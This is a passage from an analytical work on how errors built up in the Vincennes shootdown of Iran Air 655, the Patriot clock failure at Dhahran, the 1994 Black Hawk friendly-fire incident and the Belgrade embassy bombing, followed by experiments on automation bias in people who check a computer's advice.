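Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The main Aegis system queried each aircraft automatically and matched the reply to that aircraft's track, the computer's running record of it. For Flight 655, it received only the airliner's assigned Mode III code.

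One operator was also using a separate instrument that showed replies from a small area he had selected, which did not move with the aircraft. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept the setting for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner had moved on, and the selected area still covered the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The instrument displayed the code correctly, but the operator attributed it to the airliner.

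Other people then compounded the error. One crew member typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen in front of the captain, and others repeated the identification over the ship's internal circuits and to other ships. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air picture, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but he remained convinced it was an F-14. Another officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but the label stayed on the screen.

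Much of the other evidence against the aircraft was weak because an airliner would have produced it too. Any flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai that morning would have headed towards the ship. Rogers also counted the lack of an answer to the crew's nine or ten warnings as a sign of hostility. But more than half of the warnings went out on a military frequency, and crews entering the Gulf were briefed that commercial aircraft would not answer on it. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency.

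The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft on its own radar. Its captain, David Carlson, aimed a missile-guidance radar at the airliner, expecting a fighter to react because fighters carry radar warning receivers. When it did not, Carlson took this as a sign that it was civilian. According to Cox, he assumed that the more advanced Vincennes had a better picture and did not share his conclusion. Two operators on the Sides also remembered identifying a passenger flight about three minutes before the missiles hit, though the officer they said they told did not recall hearing it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* puts the recognition of the civilian code later, almost at the moment of firing, but in both accounts the Vincennes did not receive the information.

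The regional commander could not independently check the identification because his flagship had no usable live data link, so he relied on the Vincennes crew's reports alone. His approval added no evidence, though it may have made the identification seem more certain.

### The reports of a descent

As the airliner came within 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported that it was descending. He later said he had spoken in every gap on the circuit because he feared the gun battle was distracting the officers. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed these reports on without checking the altitude on his own console. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that a quick glance would have shown the aircraft was climbing. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

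Three other crew members supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had reached that conclusion independently. If they were only repeating what the coordinator had said, their reports added no evidence, as in the first section's example of an air defence crew.

To explain the original mistake, Fogarty suggested that the coordinator either misread the range as the altitude or called out only the range, which listeners took for altitude. The range of an approaching aircraft falls steadily, so either slip would have sounded like a dive. Several people remembered a figure of 7,800 feet, which may have come from the airliner falling through roughly that altitude about half a minute after the missile hit it. That would not explain the reports Rogers heard before he fired.

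Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought neither error was critical, because an unidentified aircraft flying towards a ship in combat would still have been a possible threat. Crowe may be right, but Rogers had already delayed once because a piece of evidence was missing, and he might have waited again if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code.

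The instruction to label all aircraft from Iran "assumed enemy" also worked against the airliner, because somebody had to disprove the threat and there was little time to do so. Crowe told reporters that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Crist undertook to correct the instruction.

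### Scenario fulfillment and the objections to it

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist why the crew's reports differed so much from the tapes. Drawing on their analysis, he suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously distorts information to fit a situation they already expect. On this account, the coordinator believed he was watching an F-14 attack. An attacking aircraft would probably descend, so he perceived or reported a descent and disregarded the numbers on his screen. Stress and concentration on a single task would have made this more likely.

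The theory fits the coordinator's behaviour, including his failure to change his mind after the second query. But the specialists made this diagnosis in retrospect, having arrived after the formal hearing had closed. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, says later studies gave more weight to information overload and awkward displays than to a shared bias. These explanations are compatible, because a person who has trouble finding the right number on a display has more reason to fall back on what they expect to see.

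Rogers proposed a different explanation. The Vincennes had first given the airliner track number 4474, while the Sides called it 4131. The Aegis computer correctly recognised that both ships were tracking one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was correct, but it described the aircraft that now had that number, an American jet preparing to land on a carrier.

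In her master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the recorded data with the crew's recollections and found support for this account. She concluded that confusion between two aircraft mattered more than stress. Her sources included interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the answer, but the official timeline also contains evidence for this confusion. It shows that one operator on the Vincennes briefly called up track 4474, which was moving at 448 knots. That is close to the speed crew members attributed to the airliner and well above the airliner's real speed.

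Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of track numbers because he found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That finding does not address the later theory, which concerns the reuse of 4474. But the later theory cannot easily explain why the coordinator remembered giving range and altitude mile by mile as the airliner approached, since the other aircraft was much too far away to produce those ranges. It also does not explain the military code. The most plausible account may be that the false identification came first and that a stray track number, a misread display or both then seemed to confirm it.

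The design of the displays made such mistakes easier. The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude. To tell whether it was climbing, an operator had to read the altitude from a small console display, remember it, read it again and work out the difference. According to *Machine Failing*, Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in combat, had argued during development for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The developers did not add one. The computer also gave no alert when it changed a track number.

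The tapes show other signs of trouble with the controls. In roughly the last minute before launch, the officer coordinating air defence pressed "assign" or "engage" five times when the system required him to select a weapon. He had not completed his formal qualification for the post. Better training might have helped him, but a captain cannot rely on every operator to perform well while the ship is turning sharply at 30 knots with its guns firing.

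*Machine Failing* criticises Fogarty's report for concentrating on the crew and never mentioning RCA, the company that built Aegis. The criticism is partly fair. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed" without asking whether the design suited a crew in combat. But he also recommended putting altitude on the large screens and making the code-reading instrument follow the selected aircraft, and Crowe suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending".

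Cox asks why the ship was in a gun battle in the first place. Rogers had entered Iranian waters to pursue the gunboats, a fact the Navy at first removed from the public version of the report. Other commanders in the area thought his aggressiveness had created the emergency. If so, that would help explain why the crew had so little time and attention to spare, though not why they misread the altitude.

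The errors also persisted after the engagement. The ship's written report, sent later that day, still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its air route. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three.

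### The clock at Dhahran

The Patriot failure began with an arithmetic error. A Patriot's radar first detects a fast-moving object, and the computer predicts where it will appear next if it is a ballistic missile. The radar then processes signals only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system treats it as a missile and can engage it. If the computer puts the gate in the wrong place, the system ignores the missile.

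To make the prediction, the computer needed the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. Its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless repeating fraction, 0.000110011..., much as one third is in decimal. The Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, so the computer cut off the rest. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a university course page, gives the error as about 0.000000095 seconds per tick.

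At 10 ticks per second, the system's clock counts 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours. An error of 0.000000095 seconds per tick therefore adds up to about 0.34 seconds. GAO's 1992 report on the failure, *Patriot Missile Defense*, calculated how far the gate would move as the system kept running.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
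| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system lost the missile once the gate had shifted by 50% or more, which happened after about 20 hours. By 100 hours, the shift was five times that limit. GAO's distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives the Iraqi Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour. At that speed, the 100-hour shift would be about 575 metres, still far too large for the system to track the missile.

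*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains a puzzle left by this calculation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the total time since the system was switched on. If the computer converts both times with the same slight inaccuracy, nearly all the error cancels when it subtracts one from the other. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, during which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

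When the Army adapted the Patriot to track ballistic missiles, programmers added a more accurate way to convert the clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, leaving the full 0.34-second error. Keeping the old method everywhere would have been safer, because the errors in the two times would have continued to cancel.

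### Two weeks of warning

The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in place and ran for days. American commanders had portable data recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli forces did use recorders, and on 11 February 1991 the Army's Patriot office received their data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

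The shift grew in direct proportion to running time, so simple multiplication would have shown it reaching 50% after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy but never worked out when the system would stop functioning. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February.

On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and said a correction was coming, but it did not define "very long." Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, but the crew at Dhahran had no instructions to do this at set intervals. When the Scud arrived on 25 February, their battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The battery did not fire, and the missile hit a barracks, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97, according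 to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

The timing error removed any chance the battery had of intercepting the Scud, but a working clock would not have guaranteed the soldiers' safety. Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds even when they tracked them properly.

*Machine Failing* attributes the failure to the distance between the Patriot's developers and its users, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. The first claim is persuasive because the developers did not know how crews were using the system. The second is too strong, because the Patriot office was part of the Army and had the data, the fix and a way to reach the crews. A message telling crews to restart the system every eight hours would probably have kept the range gate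 from shifting too far.

### Interpretation and arithmetic

On the Vincennes, the error grew as people interpreted it. The crew inferred an aircraft type from a stray code and expected an attack because of that type, and some of them then reported movements that fitted an attack. Nobody could have predicted from the original signal how large the error would become. It might have stopped at any point if someone had checked the altitude or given more weight to the second query. A more accurate radar would have made little difference, since the existing one was already correct.

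At Dhahran the error grew by the same tiny amount with every tick of the clock, regardless of what the crew believed. Even a perfectly attentive crew could not have found it on their screens, because the system had discarded the signals that would have shown them the missile. Because the error grew steadily, however, it was easier to prevent. Anyone with the Israeli figures could have calculated roughly when the battery would stop working and set a time limit for restarting it.

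The time available to catch the error also differed. Rogers had less than four minutes, during a gun battle, to notice that people were giving him false information. The Patriot office had two weeks, and the coupling became tight only when the Scud was in flight. In 2003, Patriot batteries had the opposite problem and shot down friendly aircraft.

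## The Black Hawk shootdown and the bombing of the wrong building in Belgrade, 1994–1999

Investigators could point to one early error in each of the Vincennes and Patriot cases, but the 1994 shootdown of two American helicopters over Iraq had no such starting point. Several units had each developed a reasonable habit, and the habits became lethal only when the units operated together. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is closer to the depot example in the first section. An officer marked the wrong building, and the people who checked the target relied on records that could not show the mistake.

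### Eight minutes over northern Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the airspace north of the 36th parallel. Air Force fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, and Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officials and supplies to Kurdish towns. Controllers in an AWACS, a converted airliner with a large radar on its roof, tracked the traffic and told pilots what other aircraft were nearby.

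On 14 April 1994, two F-15 fighters shot down two Black Hawks in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board. It was the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War, according to TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson reconstructs the sequence in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The helicopters entered the zone about an hour before the fighters, landed at Zakhu near the border, and then set off for Irbil, deep inside the zone. Standing orders required fighters to search the zone before anyone else entered. Commanders had exempted the helicopters, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The daily flight schedule gave no times for the helicopters, only the words "as required". As the F-15s approached, the air commander's representative aboard the AWACS told the lead pilot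 that nothing had changed since the briefing. Two minutes after entering the zone, the lead pilot picked up a low, slow contact on radar. The missiles hit the helicopters about eight minutes later.

The F-15s could query another aircraft's transponder for an identification code. In the most general mode, coalition aircraft used code 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it, and the Black Hawks were still sending 42. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's accident inquiry, found that the general who led the inquiry was wrong to conclude that this was why the F-15s saw no reply. With the settings the lead pilot described for some of his queries, his display should have shown any reply in that mode, whatever the code. The AWACS was receiving the helicopters' replies at the same time.

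The lead pilot also tried an encrypted mode. His display showed a friendly reply for about one second, then none for the next four or five. He reported a positive reply on the day of the shootdown, but nine days later he told the inquiry that it had been an anomaly. Nobody has fully explained why the display changed. Hills, garbled signals or faulty equipment could have interrupted a friendly reply, but an Iraqi helicopter should not have been able to produce one, so the brief reply was probably better evidence than the silence that followed.

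Nobody in the helicopters could hear the fighter pilots discussing them, because the Black Hawks had stayed on the frequency for travel to and from the zone while the F-15s had switched to the one for use inside it. Even on the same frequency, the Black Hawks could not have heard the F-15s, whose newer radios hopped between frequencies to defeat jamming. One Black Hawk had an older, incompatible radio. The other had the right one, but the air command had refused the Army the cryptographic support needed to synchronise it. Under their orders, the F-15 pilots were supposed to turn off frequency hopping when certain aircraft without the new radios were in the zone, but the list of those aircraft did not include Black Hawks.

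### What the controllers and pilots saw

On the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another handled those inside it. The first kept control of the helicopters even inside the zone, and the second did not know they were there. Leveson, Allen and Storey describe in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* how the crew then lost sight of them. When hills blocked the helicopters' signals, the letter H that marked them vanished from the screen of the senior director, who supervised both controllers. A colleague put an arrow on the director's screen to ask about them. He did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. One minute after the fighters entered the zone, the first controller deleted the helicopters' remaining label.

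At his court-martial, the senior director said that the crew did not know where the helicopters were, and that he did not want to send an inaccurate picture to commanders on the ground, who saw the same display live. Deleting an uncertain symbol avoided showing a wrong position, but it also made the airspace look empty, and the fighter pilots needed to know that friendly helicopters were somewhere in the zone. When the lead pilot first reported his contact, a controller replied that the area was clear. At the second report, a controller confirmed that something was there but did not say it might be friendly.

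The rules now required the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight. The lead pilot's pass lasted three or four seconds, and the wingman's, from further away, two or three. Each helicopter carried six American flags, but the inquiry found that the pilots were unlikely to have seen them at that speed, height and distance. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on their sides, which made them look like the Hind, a Russian helicopter that Iraq flew with weapons mounted in the same place. The pilots had trained with Army photographs of Black Hawks, all taken from the ground and none showing these tanks.

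The lead pilot announced two Hinds and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". He later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took the answer as confirmation that they were Hinds. As with the repeated reports on the Vincennes, the second pilot's report seemed to add evidence but did not. Each pilot then fired one missile.

The fighter pilots had time to report the helicopters before attacking. Any pilot who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to report it to the commander's representative on the AWACS, a rule that planners wrote to slow such encounters down. The pilots did not do so, although the representative was listening. He later testified that he had been considering whether the helicopters were bait for an Iraqi trap, and that the speed of the attack surprised him. The officer directing the mission from the ground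 told GAO that the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. By attacking so quickly, the pilots largely created the tight coupling that Perrow treated as a property of systems.

The task force commander suspected rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had scored the operation's only previous fighter kill. F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The lead pilot gave GAO different reasons for his brief look, including the danger of ground fire and of flying into the terrain. Those reasons could explain why he stayed high, but not why he fired without asking anyone.

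### Practical drift

One Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes in the shootdown. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, tried to explain how so many could build up unnoticed in a well-equipped force. He called the process practical drift, in which local practice slowly moves away from written procedure.

Planners write rules for difficult situations, when several units must coordinate precisely. On most days the units rarely interact and the rules are a nuisance, so each unit adjusts its routine to suit its own work. The adjustments save effort and cause no harm, and new arrivals learn them as normal practice. When events suddenly force the units to work closely together, each follows its own habits but still expects the others to follow the original rules.

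The helicopters usually flew only just inside the zone, so handing them to another controller and back would have been extra work for a few minutes of flying. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept using the code for outside the zone while inside it, and that nobody had told them this was wrong. On 14 April the helicopters flew much deeper into the zone than usual. The controller still responsible for them did not know that "Lima", the destination they had reported, meant Irbil, and did not look it up.

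Snook attributed the missing handover partly to a broken console, which had separated two controllers who normally sat together. Leveson and colleagues disagree, because the first controller normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. Their objection to this detail strengthens Snook's general theory, because it means the omission was habitual.

A good safety record can hide drift. The operation had run for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flying hours without a major accident, but the habits were not tested together on most of those days. Suppose that helicopters had flown deep into the zone ahead of F-15s on only ten days. Ten safe outcomes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of disaster as high as about 26% each time.

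Drift explains the F-15 pilots' conduct less well, because a senior officer had just restated the rule to their unit. A week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from the commander's representative to break off an intercept. The director of operations then met with the F-15 unit and told them that the representative's word was final. GAO could not establish whether the wingman, who commanded the squadron, attended that meeting, but officials said the incident was well known among the fighter pilots.

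### Leveson's objection to chains

The Air Force inquiry described the cause as a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the misidentification. Leveson thinks this is the wrong kind of explanation. An investigator can always trace a chain further back, so its starting point is partly a choice, and the people nearest the end tend to get the blame.

In her model, accidents happen when an organisation fails to enforce the limits that keep its work safe. Every level, from pilots to generals, controls a process. To do so, the people at each level need a limit to enforce, a way to act, a mental model of what is going on, and feedback to keep that model accurate. An analyst first lists the limits each level had to enforce, such as "do not fire at friendly aircraft" for the pilots, then asks why each level failed to enforce them and what the level above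 did that allowed this.

The table shows how this changes the reading of five items that a list of errors would include.

| The error as a list records it | What the control analysis adds |
|---|---|
| The helicopters stayed on the wrong radio frequency | Their commander knew of this as a safety measure for aircraft without the new radios, but nobody matched it in the F-15s' orders |
| The first controller did not hand the helicopters over | Nobody had ever set a procedure for handing over helicopters |
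| The AWACS crew worked badly together | It was their first day as a team, and they had done one joint simulator session instead of two, with some members absent |
| Experienced staff aboard did not correct the new crew | Nobody had defined how they should supervise; one was on a break and another was napping |
| The F-15 pilots did not know about the flight | The post that linked the Army and Air Force staffs had disappeared in a 1991 reorganisation, and nobody had taken over its duties |

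The task force commander believed that the coordination was working. When he flew as a passenger in the Black Hawks, the AWACS seemed to be monitoring the flights properly. He also flew F-16s, and saw the helicopters' schedules at their briefings. He assumed that every squadron received the schedules, but the head of that F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get them because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15s did not fly such missions, and their leader had not asked for the schedules.

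A list of the morning's mistakes would not include this, because the commander did nothing wrong that morning. He had looked for himself, but the practice he saw was an exception, the result of one squadron leader's diligence. Without formal reports or audits to correct his impression, he did not see the gap, though he was the person best placed to close it.

Even so, a chain of events explains things that the control model does not. The command structure had been flawed for years, so it cannot by itself explain why the helicopters were shot down on 14 April. Explaining that requires the sequence of events: a longer flight than usual, a label deleted a minute after the fighters arrived, and a single hurried pass. A chain also shows where there was an easy last chance to prevent the accident. The wingman told GAO that "We should have taken another pass", and one more look would probably have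 saved 26 people, whatever the problems in the command structure. In *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, Leveson herself accepts that event chains work well for failures of physical components and for relatively simple systems.

Her model has a weakness too, because after an accident an analyst can describe almost anything that was missing as inadequate control. Her study covers one operation, so it cannot show how many similar operations had the same flaws but no accident.

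The difference affected who was held responsible for the deaths. An officer who investigated the AWACS crew advised against charging them with negligent homicide, reasoning that the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". Another recommended dropping the charges against the wingman, saying the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before hearing the wingman's answer. When many people act in sequence, most of them can point to someone who acted later. The military investigated 14 officers and tried one, the AWACS senior director, whom a court-martial acquitted.

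After the shootdown, the task force painted white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades, which might have helped in the last few seconds. It also addressed earlier problems by putting helicopter flight times on the daily schedule, fitting radios that could reach the fighters, and giving an F-15 pilot a place on the commander's staff. The commander had asked for such an officer several times before the shootdown, but his superior had said that none could be spared.

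### Three hundred metres in Belgrade

In the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its repression in Kosovo. On the night of 7 May, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. According to the Los Angeles Times article *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), this was the only strike in the campaign whose target the CIA had picked.

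CIA director George Tenet explained the error to a House committee that July in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The CIA had meant to nominate as a target the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. It had the street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed coordinates for the strike. An intelligence officer consulted two local maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None marked the headquarters or showed where the Chinese embassy then stood.

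The officer then used intersection and resection, methods the military teaches for locating distant or inaccessible points on land. They give only an approximate position, and Tenet said nobody should use them to aim bombs. The building the officer identified as the headquarters was the embassy, about 300 metres from the correct building.

The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file that went to the military contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate. In Tenet's words, the error "took on the mantle of fact". People now had far more confidence in the coordinates than the method justified, although the error itself had not grown. One sentence in the file explaining the method might have prompted someone to check.

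### Why the later checks found nothing

Officials did check the target several times.

| Check | Why it could not reveal the error |
|---|---|
| Searching databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the coordinates | The databases placed the embassy at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away |
| Examining satellite images of the building | The images showed no flags, seals or other markings |
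| Comparing the coordinates on the target sheet with a database | A mapping analyst had entered the target's details in that database, so reviewers were comparing the error with itself |
| Estimating harm to sensitive sites nearby | The estimate used the same incomplete records |

Tenet called the third check circular, and it could have caught only copying errors. The database searches were slightly better, since the embassy's old address came from a different source than the target's coordinates. They failed because that outdated address, a second and unrelated error, happened to hide the first.

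American officials had visited the new embassy several times. A 1997 intelligence report on another subject gave its correct address, but nobody copied the address into the databases. Tenet explained that analysts built the databases to catalogue targets, so buildings nobody wanted to bomb received little attention. Database upkeep was also unglamorous and often the first thing managers cut.

Tenet treated the databases as the central problem and said that correct ones would have exposed the misidentification. That was true in this case only because the building was an embassy. If the officer had picked an ordinary office block 300 metres from the headquarters, perfect records of every embassy and hospital in Belgrade would not have prevented the strike. Preventing it would have required a better way of finding the headquarters or a fresh check of the building itself.

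He also said that nobody preparing a strike on a supply headquarters would reasonably have asked where the Chinese embassy was. That is fair, but somebody could have asked what stood at the chosen coordinates. Some CIA and Defense Department staff knew where the embassy was, but none of them took part in the review.

Snook's theory only partly fits Belgrade. The military reviewers relied on work that the CIA had not done, much as the F-15 pilots relied on warnings that the AWACS crew did not give. But the CIA had no established practice to drift from. It did not normally assemble complete target files, it had no written guidelines for doing so, and the Belgrade file was the first it had proposed and prepared entirely alone.

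### The officer who doubted

One intelligence officer had independent information. The officer, whose job did not include targeting, learned of the nomination by chance and remembered seeing a few years earlier that the headquarters was a block away from the marked building.

On 4 May, three days before the bombing, the officer telephoned a counterpart at the task force in Naples, described the discrepancy and promised to try to resolve it. That evening the officer found information that supported the doubt, but did not manage to pass it on before leaving for training on 6 and 7 May. The officer did not yet know that the building was on the target list.

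Back at the office on the afternoon of Friday 7 May, the officer discovered that the strike was planned for that night. The officer could not reach the original contact in Naples, and another officer there said that the aircraft was already on its way. The caller tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters. The people in Europe later said they had understood that, even so, it was still a legitimate target belonging to the same directorate. The bombs fell shortly afterwards.

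This was the only check known to have drawn on information from outside the target file, and it nearly worked. The officer was right to doubt the building, though he never suspected that it was an embassy. But the call went from one working-level officer to another, and Tenet said that the doubt never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike. The listeners also had no reason to delay the strike over an uncertain location, because their file gave no indication that the location was uncertain. The officer could only try to persuade strangers by telephone, whereas even the most junior sailor on the aircraft carriers that the Berkeley researchers studied had the authority to halt a landing.

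Tenet promised faster updates to critical records and said government agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved. In future wars, the United States would ask other governments where their buildings were. These measures mainly protected diplomatic sites, and an outdated target record was again a factor in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### China's rejection of the explanation

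The United States consistently called the bombing of the Chinese embassy an error. Cohen and Tenet (1999) did so the day after, in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, and said that the embassy was certainly not the intended target. In June, Thomas Pickering, a senior American diplomat, gave the Chinese government a fuller explanation. He also offered payments to the injured and to the families of the dead, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999).

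China told Pickering that the explanation was unconvincing, refused to accept that the bombing was a mistake, and demanded that Washington punish those responsible. Some American journalists sympathized with China's disbelief. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* called the CIA's story "goofy" and said it was no wonder Beijing would not accept the apology.

The suspicion that the bombing was deliberate was understandable, because the CIA had chosen only one target in 11 weeks and it turned out to be the embassy of a major power that opposed the war. Nearly all the public evidence for a mistake came from the government that had dropped the bombs, and China had no way to inspect the target file or question the officers. A mistake is still the more likely explanation, because it requires only an approximate method, a neglected database and reviewers who trusted the file. Tenet also admitted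 that a US officer had warned Naples about the building three days before the attack, a damaging detail that anyone inventing a cover story would have had good reason to omit.

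## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice, from 1999

In Belgrade, reviewers trusted databases that showed no embassy near the target. On the Vincennes, an adviser passed on reports of a descent without looking at his own console. These cases show that a human check can fail, but not how often, because nobody opens an inquiry when a reviewer catches the mistake. Psychologists can estimate the rate by giving many people the same faulty advice and counting how many follow it.

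The researchers distinguish two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission by missing something that the machine did not flag. A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's wrong cue, either without checking other available information or despite what it shows. The Belgrade reviewers' trust in an empty search result resembles an error of omission. An analyst who nominates the food wholesaler because software ranked it highly makes an error of commission.

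### A simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computerised aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

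The trials contained 100 events. The aid gave the right instruction for 88, said nothing about six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no announcement | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | 6 (nothing to mislead them) |
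| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while those without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen every time.

Overall, people made fewer errors with the aid than without it. The aid prevented about 11 errors per person and caused about six. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. If an error caused by the aid does more than 1.8 times as much harm as one it prevents, the aid does more harm than good. Its benefit would also disappear once it failed on about one event in five, if people went on trusting it just as much.

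The students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They followed it even though they thought it missed that many, so blind faith does not explain the results. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested whether people look at the other evidence and dismiss it, or never look. In a written scenario, 70 students had to shut down one of two aircraft engines. A computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other, and the students were told how reliable each source was. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and most chose whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that the students in the cockpit had mostly failed to look at the other evidence. However, the written scenario showed students both readings and did not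 require them to use a joystick, so it cannot rule out that people under pressure also dismiss what they see.

### A second person at the same screen

Skitka's next experiment tested whether adding a second person would help catch what one person misses. It compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the display and also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

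Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The second person made no significant difference to either figure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same conclusion in 2000.

Suppose one person misses 31% of unannounced events, roughly the average here. Two people whose misses were independent would both miss an event only about 10% of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six events. A fall that large would very probably have shown up in a comparison of this size. The two partners' misses must therefore have been strongly related, or the co-pilots must have watched very little.

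An independent check requires separate information and a reviewer who consults it without being prompted by the machine. The co-pilots had separate information, because the gauges did not depend on the aid. But both people apparently used the aid's announcements to decide when to look at the gauges, so neither looked when it made no announcement. A second reviewer with access to a separate archive has the same problem if only a warning from the software would make the reviewer open it.

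The co-pilots had arithmetic to do, which may have made the result worse than it would be in a less busy crew. They were also students, but Skitka reports that professional pilots flying a NASA simulator in pairs still made errors of both kinds. No pilots flew alone in that study, so it shows that two professionals can still make these errors, but not whether having a second pilot reduced them.

Skitka also tried three kinds of training. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directions, a second that they must, and a third was taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong directions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better. None of the training reduced omissions, and adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no effect on either kind of error. People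 can check a direction when they receive one, but they get no prompt when the aid misses an event.

### Attention, expertise and warnings

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments up to that time and argued that attention was central to both complacency and automation bias. People monitor a machine poorly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. They found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and found that training and instructions did not prevent it. Skitka's results fit this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even with the best training people still followed more than two wrong instructions in six.

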